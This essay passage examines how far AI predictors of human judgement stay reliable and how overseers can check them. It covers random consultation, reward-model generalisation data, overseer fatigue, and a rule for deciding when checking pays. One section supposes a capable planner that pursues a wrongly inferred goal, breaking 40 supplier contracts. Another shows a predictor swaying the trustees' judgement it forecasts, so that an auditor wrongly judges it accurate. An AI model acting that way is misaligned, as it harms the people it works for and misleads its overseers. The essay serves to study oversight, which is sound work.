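The limit is higher if the developers used the same cases to choose the predictor, because one of many candidates may fit those cases by luck. With N candidates, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(N/δ). Using 1,000 cases to choose among a million candidates raises the limit from 5.9% to 11.2%.

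Both limits apply to the average over the original source. Suppose 0.1% of past invoices asked for payment in a digital currency, and the predictor gets half of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 1.05%, and a test of 1,000 invoices would include about one of the difficult kind. If the company expands abroad and their share rises to 20%, the error rate becomes

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

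although the predictor itself is the same. In general, if no kind of case becomes more than w times as common, the error rate can grow at most w-fold. Here w is 200, so the limit rules out nothing. For a kind of case that never occurred before, past data sets no limit at all.

A predictor can remain efficient when the mix of cases changes, even if it becomes less accurate. Suppose it satisfies condition (c), meaning its forecasts are calibrated within every group of invoices the manager can tell apart. If the groups change in size but not in makeup, the forecasts remain calibrated within each one. She still can't predict the direction of the errors, even if there are more of them because more invoices are difficult. But the forecasts may not be calibrated for a new group, such as Yudkowsky's tenth barrel.

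### A good planner with the wrong goal

A model that predicts the outcome of long deliberation could fail on new cases in an especially harmful way. To forecast what the manager would conclude after two weeks of work, it has to decide which lines of thought are worth following, and this may take as much planning skill as she has. It might do this by inferring her goal and planning towards it. If it is excellent at planning but mediocre at inferring her goal, it could plan effectively towards the wrong one.

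Suppose that in every past case, an executive chose the cheapest plan, and that plan also kept the company's promises to its suppliers. A model that infers she wants the lowest cost will predict all of those decisions correctly. Then the company merges with a rival, and the cheapest plan is to break 40 contracts. The model forecasts that she would choose this plan and works out in detail how to do it.

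The worry is about predictors of intermediate ability, since a very accurate one would not make this mistake and a very weak one could not produce such a capable plan. People who raise it present it as a possible failure, not necessarily the most likely one. One reply is that a model can learn to predict people without a special theory of planning, much as it can learn to predict the weather. That may be true, but the overseer still wouldn't know whether the goal the model has inferred matches hers in cases unlike the past ones.

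### Measurements on unfamiliar cases

Reward models, which forecast which of two answers people would prefer, allow a direct test of how well predicted judgements carry over. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of preferences about helpfulness. They then tested each copy on all three. The table shows how often it picked the preferred answer, where guessing would score 50%:

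| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on its own test set. About 7 of those points are due to Anthropic Helpful being harder, since even a model trained on it reached only 72.6%. The other 12 or so were lost because the model was trained on different data, and they amount to about half of its possible advantage over guessing. Across all the comparisons, which included a second family of models and preferences about harmlessness, training on different data lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points.

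These datasets differ in both what was judged and who judged it. HelpSteer3 has much longer questions and answers than Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. They also tried keeping a model's internal activity close to what it was before training, which reduced the average gap from 6.4 points to 5.5 among models that had learned from a smaller model's labels.

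AI models that judge other models' work regularly encounter unfamiliar cases because developers keep releasing better models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Some judges were trained on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of a set of hard maths problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%. Every judge trained on the older answers did worse on the newer ones. Training on the newer answers instead improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers were about as good at judging the older answers as judges trained on the older answers were. Almost all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training.

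A predictor may stay accurate under one kind of change but not another. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. Its score is the chance that it ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On attempts by an agent it had not been trained on, it scored 0.795 on average after training on one other agent and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 for agents it had been trained on. But on new sets of tasks, it did no better than a version without the training, no matter how many sets it had been trained on.

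The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes similar limits. One type of reward model lost up to 7% of its accuracy when a different language model wrote the answers. Another, trained to check steps in mathematics, performed adequately in physics and chemistry but did worse in psychology and history.

A predictor's high accuracy on familiar cases does not show how much its accuracy will drop on new ones. An overseer can measure the drop only if she has judgements on the new cases.

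### Random consultation during use

Christiano's counterfactual loop supplies such judgements. As long as the predictor can't foresee the coin flip, the training cases are a random sample of the cases it handles in use. The system's design therefore satisfies the assumption behind the standard guarantee, without relying on the future to resemble the past. In his Arbital essay on training data, Christiano expects less demanding methods to be enough in most practical cases, but he values having one that should still work for extremely capable systems.

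The guarantee still concerns averages, and its strength depends on the number of consultations. Suppose a system makes ten million decisions and consults a person on 0.001% of them. That gives about 100 consultations. A kind of case that occurs once in 100,000 decisions will arise about 100 times, but the expected number of consultations on it is

100 × 0.00001 = 0.001

There is a 99.9% chance that the person never sees a case of this kind. On average, the system would make ten billion decisions, and encounter such a case 100,000 times, for each consultation on one.

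Raising the consultation rate to 1% would increase the expected number to one, with a 63% chance of at least one. But it would require 100,000 consultations, which would take about 280 person-years at five hours each.

Christiano replies that a capable predictor doesn't need an example of every kind of case. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to dropping them. Generalising this way may often work, but the guarantee no longer covers it. In rare cases, the overseer relies on the predictor's ability to generalise, which the reward models often lacked.

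Random consultation can also be slow to reveal a common problem. Suppose a change in the invoices raises the error rate to 20% overnight. The manager would need five consultations on average to see the first error. At one consultation per 100,000 decisions, the system would by then have made about 500,000 decisions, 100,000 of them wrong. Christiano accepts in *Synthesizing training data* that responding quickly to change requires frequent consultation. Wei Dai points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that a predictor that never stops learning can eventually adjust to a shift but may perform very badly in the meantime.

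*Synthesizing training data* explores a way to prepare for changes. One model learns to tell each day's real cases from the training cases, and the system stops and warns the user if that model assigns a probability above 99% to a case being real. Used alone, this would stop the system far too often, since a visible calendar would be enough to identify a new case. Christiano therefore adds a model that generates realistic cases for the next day, so that people can judge them beforehand. He calls the scheme "not very good" but thinks it suggests that the problem is practically difficult rather than theoretically impossible.

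### When the overseer changes

A predictor can become less accurate even if the cases stay the same, because people may start to judge those cases differently. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and choose the better one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study covers 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time.

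For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that voters had often compared in both years, from an average of 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The rise was similar among individual voters followed for at least a month, though the researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think better models had raised people's expectations.

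A predictor that had learned the 2023 rate for those 14 pairs would have been about 8 points too low in 2024. Anyone who knew that voters were becoming harder to please could have predicted the direction of its errors and corrected them, so the predictor would no longer have been efficient relative to that person. A predictor that is efficient in training therefore may not stay efficient if the overseer changes.

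The votes also suggest two ways to limit the loss of accuracy. One is to forecast which answer people will prefer instead of whether they will find either acceptable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so a forecast of preference would have stayed accurate for longer. The other is to correct one model's results using votes on other unchanged models in the same month, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The finance manager could do something similar by judging the same set of old invoices again every few months. If she approves fewer of them than before, her standards have changed.

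She would then have to decide which of her judgements the predictor should follow. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices during three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 participants in the analysis changed their answers to the same choice 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random.

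Models of the less stable participants had error rates 5–16% higher than models of the stable ones, and their errors increased over time. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow changes that come from reflection but not those that come from tiredness, and that it may not be possible to tell the two apart from people's choices alone. If the manager has become stricter because she learned about a new fraud, the predictor should become stricter too, but if she is only tired of the work, it should keep predicting her earlier judgement.

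### Lost skills and tired experts

Relying on a predictor may change the overseer, because people who stop making decisions can lose the skill. Christiano calls the remedy "keeping us sharp" and considers it a very weak requirement, since it applies to the person and not to each machine. One person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions each day, or even each month.

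This is a good answer for routine decisions. If the system makes ten million decisions a year and consults the manager on 100 of them, she gets about two a week to practise on. But she would almost never practise on a kind of case that occurs once in 100,000 decisions. She could forget how to recognise an elaborate fraud while staying skilled at judging ordinary invoices. Drills might help, if someone can invent realistic cases.

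*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies a faster decline. It cites an experiment with 197 radiologists whose success at recognising healthy breast scans fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Systems that choose between a model's answer and an expert's usually assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. If a model assigns its answer an 80% probability of being right, the system should hand the case to an expert who has an 85% chance of being right, but not to the same expert later if tiredness has lowered that chance to 75%.

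The system estimates the expert's current reliability from recent successes and mistakes. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it consistently did better than a standard system that doesn't account for time. However, the experts were simulated, some of them to match the declining accuracy of real people. The tests covered fatigue and other short-term changes, but not the loss of skills over years of disuse.

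The method also depends on finding out whether the expert was right, which it can do only for cases it has sent to the expert. With one consultation in 100,000 decisions, that information would nearly always be out of date. Mou and colleagues also assume that the correct answer stays the same as the expert tires, whereas the manager's judgement, which the predictor is meant to predict, can change as she tires. If developers retrain the predictor on decisions she made while exhausted, it will learn to predict what she would decide when exhausted.

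### When the predictor changes its own cases

Using a predictor can also change the cases it receives. Suppose the manager would refuse 20 of every 1,000 invoices below €1,000, and the predictor correctly gives each a 98% chance of approval. Suppliers notice that small invoices get paid the same day, so some start splitting large jobs into several bills. This adds 250 small invoices, of which the manager would refuse 50. She would now approve only 94.4% of small invoices, so the 98% forecasts are too high.

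Tests done before the predictor's release can't rule out that suppliers will change their behaviour in response to it, because they have nothing to respond to until then. Random consultation would eventually reveal the change, but retraining the predictor may lead suppliers to change their behaviour again. Christiano considers changes caused by introducing AI systems especially difficult, and such changes are unavoidable under his plan to use earlier systems to help build more capable ones.

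A predictor can also influence the judgement it predicts. Suppose a charity's trustees would have given 30% of the budget to schools, but they first see a forecast that they will give 40%, and this leads them to settle on 38%. The forecast then appears to be off by 2 percentage points, when it would otherwise have been off by 10. An auditor who compared the forecast with the trustees' final decision would conclude that the predictor was very accurate.

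Dai's remedy is to hide the predictor's output from whoever provides the correct answer until they have given it. The trustees should therefore reach their decision before they see the forecast. A commenter on Dai's essay points out that when several predictors are in use, hiding one predictor's output does not remove the influence of the others. For example, if many investors use similar predictors of share prices, each predictor may learn from prices that the others have moved.

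### Who pays for the checks

An accurate predictor may also remove people's reasons for checking it. Financial markets, the original analogy for epistemic efficiency, have a similar problem. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that prices can't fully reflect information that costs money to gather.

Suppose it costs €100 to research a company. If the share price already reflects everything the research would show, a trader who pays for it earns no more from trading than one who just looks at the price, and is €100 worse off. Nobody would then do the research, so the price could not reflect it, and the first trader to do it could make a large profit. In equilibrium in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices reflect only part of the information, because some trades happen for unrelated reasons, and the informed traders' remaining advantage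 is just enough to repay them for their research.

Suppose a company uses a predictor on its invoices, and that checking a payment costs €5 and catching an error saves €200. Checking then saves money only if the error rate is above 2.5%. If the predictor's error rate is 1%, each check costs €5 and saves €2 on average, so a company that looks only at immediate savings will stop checking. The predictor then gets no new judgements to learn from and falls behind as the invoices change. Once its error rate passes 2.5%, checking becomes worthwhile again. Under that policy, the company can't expect to keep the error rate at 1%, even if its predictor is capable of it.

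This is only an analogy, because Grossman and Stiglitz's result concerns competing traders. A company can order its staff to keep checking, as Christiano's random consultations would require. It may also save money by doing so, since one consultation can improve many later forecasts. If a consultation lowers the error rate over the next 100,000 decisions by one in 100,000, it prevents one error on average, which saves €200. The analogy is closer when many companies share a predictor, because each benefits from the others' checks and may hope to avoid paying for its own.

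## Deferring in some cases and checking in others

Suppose the payment predictor approves a transfer of €1,000,000, and the finance manager thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the approval is a mistake. She has no information that would improve this estimate, so she should believe the transfer is almost certainly fine. She may still have good reason to check it before the money leaves.

### The checking rule

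Suppose a check costs €100 of her time and has a 30% chance of exposing a mistake if there is one. If she lets the transfer go through without checking it, her expected loss is 0.001 × €1,000,000, or €1,000. If she checks it, her expected cost is €700 from mistakes she misses plus €100 for the check, or €800, so checking saves her €200 on average.

Write p for the chance of an error, d for her detection power, H for the harm she averts by catching the error, and c for the cost of the check. Not checking costs pH on average, and checking costs c + p(1 − d)H. She should therefore check when

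p × d × H > c

Here the left side is 0.001 × 0.3 × €1,000,000 = €300, and the right side is €100. Checking would be worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake were only one in 2,900.

The argument for adopting the predictions is right that a decision-maker can expect no gain from overriding them on a hunch. But a check gives her information she doesn't yet have, and she changes the decision only if the check reveals a mistake.

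With a €100 check, the rule gives different answers for different payments:

| Payment | p | d | H | p × d × H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoice | 2% | 50% | €39 | €0.39 |
| Invoice with new bank details | 3% | 90% | €4,800 | €130 |
| Large transfer | 0.1% | 30% | €1,000,000 | €300 |
| Large transfer that may rest on an expert forgery | 1% | 0.5% | €1,000,000 | €50 |

The last transfer is ten times as likely to be a mistake as the one above it, but reading the paperwork isn't worth €100 because she would almost never recognise the forgery. If phoning the supplier would expose it 90% of the time, the call is worth €9,000. So she has to choose how to check as well as which payments to check.

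The rule assumes that she never stops a good transfer. Suppose she wrongly stops 1% of good transfers, and each delay costs €30,000 in penalties. That adds about €300 to the average cost of a check, so the €300 she expects to save by checking the large transfer no longer justifies the check. However, each check also provides a training example.

### Uncertainty about the numbers

The manager will rarely know p or d exactly. If she is unsure only about p, she should use its average. Suppose she is 90% sure that the chance of a mistake is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.91%. The average is 0.1%, so she should still check the large transfer, although the check is probably a waste of money because it would save only €30 if the chance of a mistake is 0.01%.

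If she is unsure about both numbers, she needs the average of their product, which can be very different from the product of their averages. In each row below, the two possibilities are equally likely, p averages 0.1% and d averages 30%:

| First possibility | Second possibility | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.19%, d = 58% | p = 0.01%, d = 2% | €552 |
| p = 0.19%, d = 30% | p = 0.01%, d = 30% | €300 |
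| p = 0.19%, d = 2% | p = 0.01%, d = 58% | €48 |

In the last row, the predictor makes most of its mistakes on cases where she is also easy to fool, and the check isn't worth €100. The detection power in the rule is therefore her power to detect this predictor's errors, which may be much lower than her power to detect bad payments in general.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a related problem. A person has their own estimate and must decide whether to use an AI's estimate too, without knowing how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. If the AI is known to be at least slightly informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, using its estimates cautiously is guaranteed to improve accuracy on average. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person. The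 mathematics is the same if the person and the AI swap roles, so it also applies when the predictor is well understood and the overseer's ability is uncertain.

Byun and Wilder found that people's errors were positively correlated with a language model's, at 0.963 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.216 on predictions of social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.498 and −0.338, but most of the other instructions Byun and Wilder tried made little difference.

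### What the overseer can see and the model cannot

A manager who works from the same invoice as the model, and assesses it in much the same way, will tend to make the same mistakes. She is more useful if she has information the model wasn't given, such as what a supplier told her on the phone.

Sending her only some of the cases also requires a way to choose them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that send each case to either a model or a person. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to send a case to the person when they are more likely than the model to be right. The paper proves that the component that makes this choice must be calibrated well enough to identify exactly the cases where the person is better. It generally can't do this if the person's advantage comes from information the system can't see.

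Suppose the model is right about 90% of a certain kind of invoice. The manager knows the supplier personally in 30% of cases, and is then right 99% of the time. In the other 70%, she is right 80% of the time. Her average is 85.7%, so a system that can't tell which suppliers she knows will leave every invoice of this kind to the model, and 90% of the decisions will be right. If she handled the invoices from suppliers she knows and left the rest to the model, 92.7% would be right. It may therefore help to show her a short list of large payments before they go out, so that she can take over any she knows something about.

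Another option is to combine the manager's answer with the model's in every case. This uses information that she has and the model lacks, but she has to review every case and may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the model gives an invoice a 90% chance of being genuine, and the manager, who is right 80% of the time about both genuine and fake invoices, agrees. If their errors are independent, her agreement raises the chance to about 97%. If she only noticed the same features as the model, it should stay at 90%.

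Nalisnick and colleagues saw this effect when they combined an image classifier for skin lesions with simulated people. When the simulated person had only facts such as the patient's age and sex, a better-calibrated classifier gave a better combination. When the simulated person was a copy of the classifier given the same image, the most accurate combination used the worst-calibrated version.

### Testing whether an expert adds information

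An expert can be less accurate than a model and still know something useful, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out. Comparing their overall accuracy is therefore the wrong test. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a better one:

1. Choose a class of algorithms that one could realistically use for the task.
2. Divide the cases into groups within which no algorithm in the class can do much to predict the outcome. This uses the methods behind multicalibration.
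3. Within each group, measure whether the expert's judgements vary with the outcome.

If they do, the expert can separate cases that look alike to every algorithm in the class. Alur and colleagues prove that using the expert's judgement in such a group lowers the mean squared error, compared with any of the algorithms, by at least

4 × (covariance of the expert's judgement and the outcome)²

apart from a small allowance for imperfect groups. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together.

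The clerk who could tell apart the two halves of the disputed invoices would pass this test. The manager would approve 80% of the first half and 20% of the second. If the clerk answers 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, the covariance of these answers with the manager's considered judgement is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the formula gives an improvement of 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. This equals the reduction in mean squared error, from 0.25 to 0.16, when the company replaces the predictor's 50% forecasts with 80% and 20%.

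Passing the test doesn't show why the expert does better. The expert might have extra information or just combine the same information in a way the algorithms can't. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) explains that if the class of algorithms includes every calculation a person could perform, an expert who passes must know something that isn't in the data.

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at recognising a collapsed lung. The radiologists were no better overall, but they did better on the 148 patients (29.6%) whom all eight algorithms classified as positive, by the study's covariance-based measure of accuracy.

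The published rates imply that 42 of those 148 patients did not have a collapsed lung. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of them but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106 who did have one. The radiologist was therefore right about 107 patients, and the algorithms were right about 106. If missing a collapsed lung is much worse than a false alarm, letting this radiologist overrule the algorithms would do harm.

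The radiologist's opinion is still informative. Before hearing it, a doctor should give each of the 148 patients a 72% chance of having a collapsed lung. Afterwards, the chance is 79% if the radiologist agrees with the algorithms and 49% if not. The drop to 49% might be a good reason to order another scan. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so any habits that radiologists share would make the three look better than they are.

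The finance manager could use the same test to find out whether a ten-minute look at an invoice is worth her time. She would need to compare a sample of her considered judgements with her quick ones. Alur and colleagues assume that the mix of cases stays the same and that predictions don't affect outcomes, so she would have to repeat the test as the invoices change.

### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

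A system can also decide for itself when to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that learns to act like a human demonstrator. It starts with hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act.

At each step, the imitator considers only its leading hypotheses. A hypothesis qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every other hypothesis at least as likely, where α is a small number the designers choose. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator consults the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

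Suppose two hypotheses about the manager are still in the running:

| | Approve | Refuse | Consult her |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 90% | 10% | |
| Second hypothesis | 60% | 40% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If the first hypothesis is true, the overall chance of a refusal is 10% from the imitator plus 30% × 10% from the manager, or 13%. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator itself is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action, so it will never do something the demonstrator would never do.

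This rule handles Yudkowsky's ten barrels well. After nine red barrels, "they are all red" and "the tenth is white" fit the data equally well. If both are leading hypotheses, the lowest probability they give each colour is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask. It will also ask at many barrels that turn out to be red, but it can't keep asking forever. The probabilities of all the hypotheses must add up to 100%, so only a limited number can be probable enough to be leading hypotheses.

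Cohen and colleagues prove three main results. The imitator consults the demonstrator less and less often. The true hypothesis always stays among the leading ones with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability. Events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. The results don't require the situation to restart, so they cover mistakes that nobody can undo.

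The third guarantee is numerically very weak. If w is 0.1% and α is 0.001%, there is a 99% probability that the true hypothesis always remains under consideration. But with two possible actions, the formula gives no useful bound on the probability of a bad event unless the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below about e^(−3,600,000), so in practice the guarantee is useful mainly for things the demonstrator would never do.

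The method did much better than its guarantee in a small simulation. An imitator with about 530,000 hypotheses learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 steps it consulted the demonstrator about 487 times, and no client left. Only about three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of its recommendations.

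The proofs assume that the true description of the demonstrator is on the imitator's list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since no computer model describes a person exactly. If every hypothesis on the list is wrong in the same way, they will agree, and the imitator won't ask. The designers must also choose an α well below w without knowing w. And like any faithful predictor, the imitator will copy the demonstrator's mistakes.

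### Asking about unfamiliar cases

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that asks for help mainly when a case is unfamiliar. The agent faces a series of cases, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that chance. Its aim is to get through the whole series without a catastrophe.

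The agent consults the mentor at random with a small probability, and uses the answers to learn which policies match the mentor's choices. Otherwise it picks an action from a policy that has matched well so far, and consults the mentor when the case is too far from every stored case in which the mentor chose that action. Unlike Christiano's random consultations, this method would catch the first example of a very rare kind of case if it looked unfamiliar.

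Plaut and colleagues first prove that the problem can't be solved in general. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible cases into many small regions where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent in the others, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

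If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the result is much better. As the series gets longer, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of cases in which it asks the mentor approaches zero.

This can take a very long time if each case has many features. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the guarantee for a million cases with one feature each allows the agent to ask in about 10% of cases and run an extra risk of about 1%. With ten features, those figures rise to 72% and 52%. These are upper limits, so a real system might do better.

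The guarantee also depends on the mentor being safe, because it compares the agent's risk with the mentor's. An agent that matched Anthropic's testers, for example, would be dangerous. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

The other main assumption is that similar cases call for similar actions. If the agent does what the mentor did in an earlier case, the added risk can be at most L times the distance between the two cases, for some constant L. A good forgery breaks this assumption because the forger makes it look as much like a genuine invoice as possible. If approving a forgery is always disastrous, and the forgery is only 0.01 away from a genuine invoice, L must be at least 100. The limit on the agent's extra risk is proportional to L, so it is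 at least 100 times as high as with L = 1. The agent may also not ask the mentor, since the forgery looks familiar.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work where actions can have permanent effects. Without help, such an agent may face two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, and have no way to tell which is which. With a mentor, its average shortfall per step relative to the mentor's performance approaches zero, and it again asks for help less and less often. This agent, too, has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar.

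### When a model withholds its prediction

In selective prediction, a model predicts in some cases and leaves the others to a person. Designers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that the person decides those other cases as well as they would without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians.

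Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, one group saw all of an AI model's predictions. For the second group, the researchers withheld the predictions they knew to be wrong, along with a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the prediction was wrong or was one of those few:

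| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Seeing wrong predictions made the clinicians less accurate, an effect known as automation bias. Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce missed treatments. The remaining accuracy gap, 55% versus 62%, was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

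The clinicians may have taken the lack of model output about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that it was not such a sign. Or the conditions that did appear in the model's output may have come to mind more easily. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had.

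Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice might explain part of the difference from that baseline. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. No real system could do this, so a real system would probably show some wrong predictions and withhold more of the right ones.

In the study, the clinicians gave 69% of the needed treatments when working alone, but only 58% after the model had withheld its prediction. The detection power in the checking rule can therefore depend on how a case reaches the overseer. A company that measured the finance manager's detection power before installing the predictor might overestimate how many errors she will catch afterwards.

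### Checking more after an error

The chance of an error can also change from day to day. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent's recent errors helped to predict its next ones in both datasets they examined, one of coding sessions and one of other tasks with several steps. The coding test was small, with 52 errors in 78 sessions. An early error may cause later ones, or the difficulty of the task may cause both. Either way, an error is a reason to raise p in the checking rule.

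Suppose a mistaken payment costs €100,000, the manager's detection power is 30% and a check costs €100. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.33%. The chance is normally 0.1%, so she lets the payments through. After an error, the chance jumps to 1%, and the excess over 0.1% then halves each day. A check saves an average of €300 on the day of the error, €165 the next day and €97.50 the day after that. She can stop checking on that third day because a check then costs more than it saves.

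Yan and colleagues trained a system in a simulation to decide when a human should take control from an AI and when to hand it back. When the AI started in charge, the system gave the human control for 0.9% of the time if errors had little tendency to cluster, 46.4% if the tendency was moderate and 73.6% if it was strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below its normal level to 25% above cut the human's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that human checking makes further errors less likely.

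The method also assumes that the supervisor notices errors promptly. A failed command in a coding session is visible at once, but a fraudulent payment may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains a month later. By then, the two days when the manager should have been checking have passed, and her best option may be to review the payments from those days and try to recover the money.
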